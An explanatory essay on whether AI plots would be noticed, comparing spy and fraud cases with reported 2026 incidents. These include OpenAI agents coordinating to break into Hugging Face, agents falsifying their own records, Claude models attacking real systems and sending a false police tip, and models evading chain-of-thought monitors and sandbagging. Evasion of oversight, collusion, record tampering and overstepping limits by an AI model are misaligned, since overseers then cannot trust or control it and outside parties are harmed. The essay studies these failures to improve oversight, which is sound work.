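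But Freund, who is not a security analyst, found the backdoor while trying to explain a fault. The people whose job was to review Tan's contributions had found nothing, and the new versions raised no suspicion because they came from the person authorized to publish them. Freund said that his discovery "really required a lot of coincidences", according to TechRepublic's *XZ Utils Supply Chain Attack*. If the backdoor had run a little faster, he would have had nothing to investigate, and the code would probably have spread much further.

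He could also find out for certain whether the slow login came from an attack. The delay alone was weak evidence, since software is almost always slow for innocent reasons, but he could trace it to its source and read what was there. A post-mortem would have settled Harold Shipman's case in much the same way. The engineer at the utility has no such fault to trace if the AI's control units all work perfectly.

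Cox describes the attack as apparently the first serious *known* one of its kind on widely used open-source software. A similar attack that caused no slowdown might still be in place, undetected.

### Nine years of good explanations

The CIA officer Aldrich Ames made far more mistakes than Jia Tan and lasted much longer. He began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985. That June he handed over documents identifying more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's best Soviet sources. The FBI arrested him in February 1994. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) that by the time of his arrest he had caused more damage to national security than any other spy in the CIA's history.

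The CIA didn't lack signs of trouble. Its Soviet sources began to disappear within months, and the Soviets eventually executed ten of them. But each time something pointed to a traitor, there was another way to account for it:

| When | What people at the CIA noticed | How they explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1985 | The Soviets were catching CIA sources | Edward Lee Howard, a former employee, had betrayed them |
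| Late 1985 to 1986 | The KGB had also caught sources Howard never knew about | The KGB was intercepting messages, or each case had failed for its own reasons |
| 1986 | Some new sources were surviving | Whatever the problem had been, it was over |
| 1986 | On a lie-detector test, Ames reacted to a question about foreign spies approaching him | He was worried that they might approach him in Rome, his next post |
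| 1987 | Nobody could yet account for many of the losses | A Marine guard had let the KGB into the embassy in Moscow |
| 1989 to 1991 | Ames had paid $540,000 in cash for a house | His wife's family in Colombia was rich |

Several of these explanations were reasonable. Howard was a traitor, and he probably had betrayed some of the sources. The KGB also worked hard to supply false ones, and sent an officer to tell the CIA that five of the cases had failed because of poor spycraft. Analysts spent much of the next two years on that story.

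The scale of the losses also made a mole seem less likely. Experienced spy-catchers believed that if the KGB had someone inside the CIA, it would never draw attention to him by arresting everyone he named. This was sensible, and Ames's handlers apparently agreed, since they told him they regretted the arrests but that their political leaders had felt they had little choice.

In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames was living beyond his means. The tip was excellent because the colleague knew about the lost sources, knew that Ames had had access to them, and knew his wife's family well enough to say that they weren't wealthy. But the investigator who received it had recently spent a year on another employee from the same division who was also spending more than he earned. That money had turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance, so the new case must have looked familiar. The investigator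 found three suspicious transactions, left for a two-month training course, and came back to other leads that seemed more urgent.

In 1991 Ames took another lie-detector test. To keep him from realising he was under suspicion, the CIA wanted the test to seem routine, so the examiner asked nothing specific about the house or the cars. Ames passed on the second attempt. According to the file notes, one examiner doubted that Ames was a spy but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation". Soon afterwards an officer in Bogotá reported, on thin evidence, that his wife's family was indeed prosperous, and the CIA put the inquiry on hold.

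The investigators made progress once they began comparing people. They had listed 198 employees with access to the lost cases. If one of them was the traitor, the base rate was about 1 in 200, roughly 500 times the 1 in 100,000 assumed for the utility. In 1992 they obtained Ames's bank records and compared them with the dates of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. Many of the deposits came just after a meeting. A rich family in Colombia could explain the money, but not its timing.

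The banks had held those records since 1985. By the end of that year, the CIA's Soviet division knew that Howard alone could not explain the losses, but it took nearly seven more years to become fairly sure that Ames was responsible. Catching him earlier would have saved later victims, but probably not the sources he named in June 1985, who could have been saved only in the weeks or months after he named them.

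Ames spied for years despite repeated slips. He was often drunk at work, left his safe open, failed to report meetings with Soviet officials and drove to the office in a Jaguar. On a trip in 1993, he lent his boss a laptop full of classified files to play games on. His slips did lead to his conviction in the end, which is fair evidence for the optimists. But for years, people had taken them as signs that he was a mediocre officer with a rich wife.

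Informers helped less than they might have because Ames betrayed the CIA's sources, partly to keep them from exposing him. From 1987, the CIA and FBI tried to recruit Soviet officers who could explain the loss of those sources, but the effort produced little in seven years. A plotter with access to the secrets of those watching for plots can silence the people most likely to talk.

### Frauds and the money they leave behind

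Spy cases are rare and dramatic, so they may give a distorted picture. Workplace fraud is common enough to study statistically. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly collects cases from its members, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection, according to Accounting Today's *Organizations lose 5% to fraud each year*. A third lasted less than six months and 5% lasted more than five years, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. They were almost three times as likely to uncover a fraud as internal audits, the next most common method, and 55% of the tips came from employees, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. Employee tips therefore exposed roughly a quarter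 of all these frauds.

These figures support the view that covert schemes tend to come out, and that people who happen to be nearby expose them more often than auditors do. But an undiscovered fraud has no recorded length, so the sample leaves out the most successful cases. Even the frauds in the sample would often have been caught too late if detection had been useful only in the first year.

Most of the culprits, 84%, had also behaved in ways that might have aroused suspicion (Folsom Local News, *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag*, 2026). The ACFE's warning signs include refusing to take holidays and being unusually close to a customer or supplier. To judge how strongly such a sign points to fraud, an employer would also need to know how many honest employees show one. If half of them do, the likelihood ratio is only 1.7. If one in ten does, the ratio is 8.4, which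 is useful but still nowhere near enough to accuse anyone.

Ames's spending is also a test of the claim that some steps are impossible to hide. Between April 1985 and November 1993 he took home about $336,000 in salary and spent at least $1.4 million. His colleagues in Rome knew he was spending heavily and talked about it. He had mainly prepared an innocent explanation for the spending rather than hiding it.

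A hostile AI would often find such reasons easily. Computers, money and electricity are useful for almost any large task, so an honest AI with an ambitious assignment would ask for them too. The request would be impossible to miss, but its likelihood ratio may be close to 1. An unavoidable step gives a plotter away only if somebody knows how much the honest version of the work would require. Ames's spending stood out because his salary was a fixed sum. Similarly, if the utility had worked out in advance how much computing power the maintenance system needed, it would have reason to question a request for ten times as much.

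### Steps too small to resist

A plan can succeed even when the people watching see clearly where it is going. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the method's name to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling uses the example of a child told not to go in the water to show how small steps can erode a commitment. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. He wades about, going no deeper at first, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Governments have the same trouble with their commitments. No country goes to war because a few drunken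 soldiers have wandered over its border, so an opponent can always start with an intrusion too small to bring a response and increase the pressure slowly.

The child's parents can see him the whole time and probably guess that he wants to swim, but they never find a moment when a few more centimetres of water seem worth a quarrel. An engineer at the utility might likewise suspect a takeover by step 5 and decide that nobody will thank her for a fight over who writes the software. Maass argues that salami tactics are more attractive when the victim would lose a lot by resisting and is unlikely to reverse what has happened. Both conditions would hold for a half-finished modernisation of a power grid.

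We can tell the two failures apart by asking how the engineer would react if someone handed her the complete list of steps. If she would be astonished and stop the update, she had failed to recognize the plan. If she would say she had suspected as much but never had grounds to object, recognition wasn't the problem. The utility's files might look identical in both cases, with ten approvals and no complaints, so an investigator with only the files could easily misidentify the failure.

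Each failure also makes the other more likely. An engineer who only considers whether each step is bad enough to stop will never add up the evidence from all of them, and so may never become suspicious. She would do better to track a running total, such as the number of substations that staff can still operate by hand, and decide beforehand how low it may fall. If it fell below that limit, she would have a reason to stop, regardless of how the latest step looked or what anyone believed about the AI's motives.

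Salami tactics can fail. Schelling thinks the Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time and didn't realise until the missile crisis of 1962 that American patience had a limit. He suggests that a defender who can't police every small intrusion should sometimes react strongly and unpredictably to one, so the opponent can never be sure which intrusions are safe. A utility could copy this by thoroughly investigating a few routine requests chosen at random, which would also catch some plots that nobody had suspected.

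### Would copies of one AI inform on each other?

A hostile AI might have copies of itself as accomplices. A company can run thousands of copies of the same AI at once, and if each could betray the rest, Grimes's model would suggest that a large plot among them could not stay secret for long. But the model assumes that leaks are independent and that every conspirator has some chance of leaking, as Grimes (2021) explains in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. These assumptions may not hold for copies of one AI, because they start with the same training and may well share the same goals, while human conspirators have their own consciences, debts and marriages.

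The chance that someone confesses to a plot depends heavily on whether its members decide independently. Suppose a plot has 1,000 members and each has a 1% chance of confessing. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one confesses is 99.996%. If they are copies so alike that either all of them would confess or none would, the probability is 1%, however many copies there are.

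Real copies would fall in between. They get different instructions, see different information and choose their words partly at random, so one may do what the others would not. Companies use AI on such a large scale that even slight independence could matter. A model that confessed once in a million conversations would confess about ten times in ten million. Somebody would then have to notice those confessions and believe them, even though AI models also write untrue things about themselves. There is little evidence yet on how often copies would inform on each other, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no attempt by OpenAI's agents to warn humans.

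Accidental leaks probably carry over to AI plans better than confessions do. A thousand copies of an AI take a thousand times as many actions as one, and if they share a weakness, they may repeat the same mistake in many places, which makes it easier to spot. Unlike spy-catchers, developers can also put the same copy in the same situation thousands of times, change one detail at a time, and see whether its behavior changes. If they catch one copy, they also learn a good deal about the others.

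But companies lose much of this advantage if they rely on copies of the same model to monitor it. In August 1985 a KGB colonel named Vitaly Yurchenko defected to the United States and gave the CIA information that exposed Howard, which fits the leak argument. But Ames was one of the three officers who questioned Yurchenko, and he passed everything Yurchenko said to the KGB. Similarly, if a model is hostile, a copy asked to check its work may help it instead of reporting it. A different model, trained by different people, would be less likely to share the hostile model's aims, though it might still miss the same things.

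## How long did AI developers take to notice what their own agents were doing?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task through many actions, such as running programs. OpenAI owned the computers its agents worked on and kept transcripts, which record an agent's actions and often its written reasoning. Few observers could expect better access, but OpenAI didn't realise what its agents had done until 69 days after one of them left the first note for others.

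The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, not plotting a takeover. In this test, an agent must break into software through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that kept failing looked for ways to cheat.

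### What OpenAI saw, and when

Each agent should have worked alone, and many should have had no access to the internet. But they shared an internal store of software packages. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for a training task left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began to find such notes the next day and added their own, and the store became a message board. (An agent had left a stray file there as early as 20 April, but the note of 12 May is the first known message.)

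The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 gives the dates on which its staff noticed something, and what they did about it:

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing went on | 55 |
| 27 June | An alert showed something probing the internal network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | 23 |
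| 5 July | The store had crashed under the agents' traffic the night before. Staff found that someone had gained an administrator's control of it | Staff took the store offline and repaired it, and tests resumed on 7 July | 15 |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | 3 |
| 19 July | An alert showed odd activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests within six hours | 1 |

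The agents first broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, so OpenAI had until then to prevent the attack. The sighting in May came 46 days earlier, the alert in June 14 days earlier and the investigation of the crash six days earlier. If OpenAI had paused the tests on any of those dates until it understood what the agents were doing, they would probably not have broken into Hugging Face.

Some people at OpenAI knew a good deal about the agents' activity, although The Indian Express describes two months of hacking "without anyone realizing what the agents were doing". The staff who followed up the June alert knew about the message board. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know it existed. At Pearl Harbor, too, people in the organisation had information that never reached the commanders who needed it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight,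 some signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight bias may make those signals look clearer than they were, but staff had identified the message board at the time.

The staff who let the June test continue may have had an understandable reason. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an agent probing nearby computers can look like it is doing its job. The alert was therefore only modest evidence that something was wrong. The message board was harder to explain this way, because nothing in the test required agents to talk to one another.

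In July, the responders treated the incident as a fault in the store. They closed the routes the agents had used and replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. This fixed a real fault, but the responders did not connect it to a habit that the research model that later led the attack had learned and would bring to the next test. That model had been in training while agents were using the board. OpenAI has since found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became much more frequent over one of the training runs behind it. On 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents set up a new message board.

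### A plan less than two days old

The plan to attack Hugging Face was about 45 hours old when an agent broke in. It did not exist in May, so it was not hidden for 69 days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to the morning of 9 July, when an agent noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the others whether anyone had a login. Another agent found working logins the next day and broke in early on 11 July.

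No agent had formed the plan yet in May, so someone who read every note then could not have discovered it. Tokyo's request for ship positions at Pearl Harbor was ambiguous for a similar reason. Some hints did point towards Hugging Face in particular. On 26 May, agents had used other people's logins to write files there, but OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the later attack.

Someone reading the notes in May could have discovered the more general fact that agents were ignoring the limits on their work and helping one another do so. She could not have deduced who would be harmed, but she would not have needed to. A standing rule that any unauthorised internet access halts the test would have protected Hugging Face without anyone recognising a plan, much like the utility's two-person rule for keys. Someone who waited for signs of the attack itself would have had less than two days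 to find them among tens of thousands of messages.

### How the victim noticed first

Hugging Face recognized that it was under attack even though it had no transcripts and did not know who the attacker was. On 13 July, about two days after the first break-in, it shut the agents out of its systems and asked a cloud provider to lock them out of a customer's machine they had been using as a base. It told the public about the attack three days later.

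Hugging Face had an easier judgment to make than OpenAI, whose staff were looking at agents assigned to hack. No outsider had a legitimate reason to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, so any sign of someone doing so was very strong evidence of an attack, whatever the intruder wanted. Hugging Face recognized the attack in time to end it, but by then the agents had copied some of its private code and data. The attack had already weakened considerably the day before, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why.

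OpenAI discovered its part in the attack on Hugging Face while investigating a separate intrusion into its own systems, which had set off an alert on 19 July. Staff found Hugging Face logins among files that agents had stored with an outside service. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those logins after the break-in and had found the address of OpenAI's software store in its own records. Comparing two sets of records had exposed Aldrich Ames, and if the two companies had compared theirs on 17 July, when OpenAI called as a worried customer, they might have made the connection three days sooner.

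### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Once OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, it invited three outside researchers to find out what the agents had been trying to do: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They first came for two days at the end of July, and OpenAI asked them back twice, for six days on site in all. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares the transcripts to about 10,000 novels. This was too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

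METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, that about 700 of them had joined the attack, and that the agents had misunderstood how their tasks were scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would look through their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the answer in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to get past the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face partly to look for clues about it.

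This could easily have misled an observer who knew the agents' goal. If she had used Ramírez and Geffner's method and known how OpenAI really scored the test, she would have calculated that the shortest way to pass was to submit the answer at once. The break-in would have looked like an enormous detour, and she might well have concluded that the agents had some other goal. To understand their actions, she would have needed to know what they wrongly believed.

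Even with the transcripts available, the two accounts published that August disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. METR's view seems better supported, because the agents already had a way to produce the answers and many were sure that their tasks had no proper solution.

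The researchers' view of the incident also "changed in big ways" over the six days, Cotra told The Indian Express. Some of the agents' names began with "PHASEONE", which the researchers took on their first two visits to mean a phase of a joint project. On the third visit, they learned that it usually referred to a particular agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Wijk said that the agents' private vocabulary had often confused the AI analysts, although the researchers felt almost fluent in it by the end.

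This is good evidence for Deutsch's view that humans can understand what an AI has done, given enough time and the right tools. But the researchers published their findings four weeks after they arrived, while the agents had needed only two days to go from an idea to a break-in. An investigation at that pace could not have warned anyone in time. Still, deciding whether to halt a test requires far less understanding than explaining what went wrong.

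### Analysts that believed what they read

The AI analysts made the investigation possible, but they were not reliable. METR reports that one left a large amount of data out of a chart, and that the researchers did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts also tended to see events as the agents under investigation did. Wijk told The Indian Express that the dominant problem with the AI analysis was that "it was very credulous". In one episode, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, which the researchers had review the write-up, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had approval from "the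 board". This was the message board where the other agents in the attack had approved the idea.

The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch an analyst lying, but was not confident that it would have. The CIA unknowingly ran a similar risk when it let Ames question the defector Yurchenko. METR knew about the risk but could do little about it. The analysts produced more than a thousand pages, much of it hard to follow, and the researchers could check only a part. Better instructions somewhat reduced the analysts' errors. METR thinks that a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of them, but no human could have done the work in six days.

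Greenblatt wrote afterwards that nobody has good methods for understanding or overseeing what "swarms" of AI agents do and want. He noted that the analysts were about as capable as the agents they were studying. A more capable analyst would presumably make fewer mistakes, but a company testing its best model may have nothing better to check it with.

METR is also frank about how much its investigation left out:

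- OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The notes in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July were out of scope. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the later intrusion was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was.
- The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.
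- In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases that the researchers found were small and obvious experiments. They could not rule out subtler ones.
- OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published findings. METR says that, apart from the cases it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It adds that while drafting it kept in mind the danger of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

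### Seven months in the files

Other developers had similar incidents in their own records. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three more cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet.

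To find these cases, Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, its staff found a set that the search had left out. This set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had therefore held the evidence for about seven months without noticing it, despite having run a review to find this kind of case.

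Anthropic then ran a much larger search, covering roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The four incidents comprised seven test runs, fewer than one in a million of the transcripts Claude reviewed. A company can evidently search its records for rare events on a scale that no human staff could manage. But Anthropic already knew what to look for, and the first scan would probably have missed a scheme that involved no internet access. Claude was also judging transcripts of Claude, so the search may have shared some of the weaknesses of METR's analysts.

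Anthropic also changed its mind about what the transcripts meant. In July it said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, as Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning. By 9 September Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Researchers reran the model from various points in the transcript, making it clearer each time that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever conclusion let it continue the task.

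When researchers gave the Mythos 5 transcript to one of Anthropic's newer monitors, the monitor accepted the model's argument that nothing was real and raised no alarm. Anthropic had made the same mistake in July. As in METR's investigation, doubting the model's reasoning was harder than following it. The monitor did catch the other cases.

Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that Claude had goals beyond its assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. METR will investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with wider access than it had at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute found in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

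### A false tip about a murder

On the evening of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description in the area", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page contained no description of a suspect. The model's instructions forbade it to log in or share personal information, but not to submit forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone.

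Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police's unsolved murder website. It discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The police website had marked the tip as spam. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that police found it in their records only after Anthropic contacted them. The spam filter had prevented any harm to the investigation, but it did not alert anyone that an AI was posing as a witness.

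Anthropic disclosed this along with other unintended actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes their real-world impact as minimal and the actions as much less serious than the break-ins. That seems right, but the tip is still useful evidence about detection because it involved no strategy. It went unnoticed for 72 days because nobody had looked at the transcript, where any reader would have seen the problem in seconds.

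It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company was slow to notice an incident or slow to disclose it. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. It has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. The known cases are therefore an incomplete sample, which may leave out incidents that a company caught quickly but did not disclose, as well as incidents that nobody has found.

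### Would anyone have noticed if they had been looking?

OpenAI and Anthropic both switched off some of their usual safeguards for these hacking tests to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI later ran the automatic review system it offers to customers on some of the recorded runs, and in these early experiments it flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run. OpenAI also believes that its current monitors, which read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

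Both companies ran these checks on incidents they already understood, which is easier than catching a new one. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a determined watcher would need 69 or 72 days. OpenAI had previously focused on monitoring the reasoning of agents used for programming inside the company, and paid less attention to research tests like these.

Most of the delay had little to do with the limits of human understanding. Anthropic's staff had not looked at the right transcripts. Some of OpenAI's staff did, and those who traced the June alert correctly worked out that agents were messaging one another. But nobody connected the messages with the later crash and the model's training, and the news did not reach the people who could have acted on it. Better procedures can correct such failures, which should encourage anyone who expects hostile plans to come to light.

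The agents were also much easier to catch than a careful plotter would be. They tampered with their own records to fool the automatic scorer, but neither OpenAI nor METR found much sign that they tried to fool people. They discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning, and they sent so much traffic to the store that it crashed. An AI that wanted control of a power grid would have good reason to hide its activity better. A company that has learned to catch agents like these may not catch one that hides well, though it will at least have people reading the records.

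OpenAI has since changed its rules so that the most serious alerts reach someone at any hour, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If this rule had covered the alert of 27 June, the people who traced it would have had to stop the test even though they did not know what the messages were for. Whether the company keeps to the rule will probably depend on how often false alarms stop work.

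## Could reading an AI's reasoning reveal a plan before it is carried out?

AI developers can come closer to reading a suspect's mind than spy-catchers can. Most of today's leading models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. Developers can also record the calculations inside a model, or rerun it from any point in a transcript to see what it does when one detail changes. They don't always use these methods. OpenAI cut off access to the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so METR could not question it. If an AI writes down its plan before carrying it out, anyone who reads the text in time can see the steps, and recognizing the plan is then almost as easy as understanding it after disclosure.

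How much this would help the engineer at the utility depends on what the AI writes. At step 4, it might write, "End the drills, so that nobody can switch the grid by hand once I hold the key." That would expose the plan three steps before the last useful moment. But it might write only that the drills require overtime pay and occasionally cause a blackout. An honest system would also write this, because it is true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Or the AI might submit the proposal without writing any reasoning, and she would have only its actions to judge.

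### Why an AI might write its plan down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, makes the best-known case for reading an AI model's reasoning. It describes an automated monitor, usually another AI model, that reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action or investigate further.

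A monitor can read a model's reasoning partly because the model has to write some of it down. A model passes information up through a fixed stack of layers, about 100 in the most advanced models according to *The Specter Of Neuralese*, and then produces a word or part of a word. If a problem needs more steps than the stack allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in at the bottom, using the text as working memory. Models also tend to write out reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues trust this habit less, because a model might lose it or learn to override it.

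Models that misbehaved in tests often first wrote things like "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". Korbak and colleagues thought that many of the most serious harms, especially those that require planning ahead and avoiding detection, would probably take a lot of reasoning. If so, monitoring an AI's reasoning would work best against the careful schemes that are hardest to detect from actions alone. A two-year plan to seize a power grid leaves few clues in purchasing records, but an AI of today's usual design could hardly devise one without writing down a good deal of its reasoning.

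Korbak and colleagues also warned that this opportunity was fragile. The text might contain only the innocent part of the reasoning. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. If they reward it only for right answers, its reasoning may drift away from readable English. New designs might also let a model do more of its reasoning without words. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) has since identified badly specified training rewards as another risk.

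### How readable is the reasoning now?

*Monitorability* is how accurately a monitor can predict some property of a model's actions, such as whether the model is cheating. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes OpenAI's set of tests for it. In some of them, testers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, check whether it changes the model's behavior, and then see whether a monitor can tell this from the reasoning. In others, the monitor must identify which of a few possible routes the model took to a solution, or find evidence that the model relied on a property of the answer that the testers knew in advance. Longer reasoning has generally been easier to monitor.

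Early results were encouraging. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025) rated models on whether a reader could follow their reasoning and whether it contained the steps that led to the answer. The leading models of the time scored well, but nobody had asked them to hide anything.

In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities reported on whether models can control their reasoning when told to, for instance by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking managed this only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. An older model, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already" and then used it four more times. Models that struggle to keep a single word out of their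 reasoning would presumably also struggle to keep a hostile plan out of it.

That reassurance lasted about six months, until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives figures from more than 13,000 tasks. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed instructions to change how it reasoned in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The March figure isn't directly comparable, because it is for reasoning of a different length.

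When testers told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only actions and no written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected.

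OpenAI notes that these findings come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and therefore thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned, meaning more inclined to do what its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Astra may misbehave less often, but if the flags depend partly on what a model writes in its reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehavior that the monitor missed.

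*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that Anthropic had raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, but still legible and informative.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and colleagues concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Better basic training and some design changes let models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both make a model better at controlling what it writes. But the study from March found that one kind of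 reinforcement learning made models much worse at it. The effect apparently depends on how developers do the training, so they may be able to influence it.

Journalists have reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, which sends information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. This design lets a model do more of its reasoning without text, but OpenAI has not fully confirmed that Astra uses it, according to Davies and Bearman.

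### What the text leaves out

A model's reasoning can omit what drove its decision even if nobody has told the model to hide anything. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave four openly available models hard problems, including one that required diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's symptoms, laboratory values and characteristics such as age and sex. They compared how often a model was right with and without a given fact in the prompt.

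Suppose that a model makes the right diagnosis in 50% of runs if it knows the patient's sex and in 40% if it doesn't. Knowing the sex must then have mattered in at least a fifth of the correct answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.20

Here p₁ is the share of correct answers with the fact, and p₀ is the share without it. If the reasoning were fully monitorable, it would mention the influence of the patient's sex in at least 20% of the correct answers. If it does so in only 2% of them, it scores 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.1 out of 1.

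In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the models almost never mentioned either influence. The researchers counted only cases in which a model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without written reasoning, so the models needed the text to reach the answer and were not just justifying one they had already reached. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model might need the text for one part of the problem, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, and then take another fact into account in a single pass through its layers.

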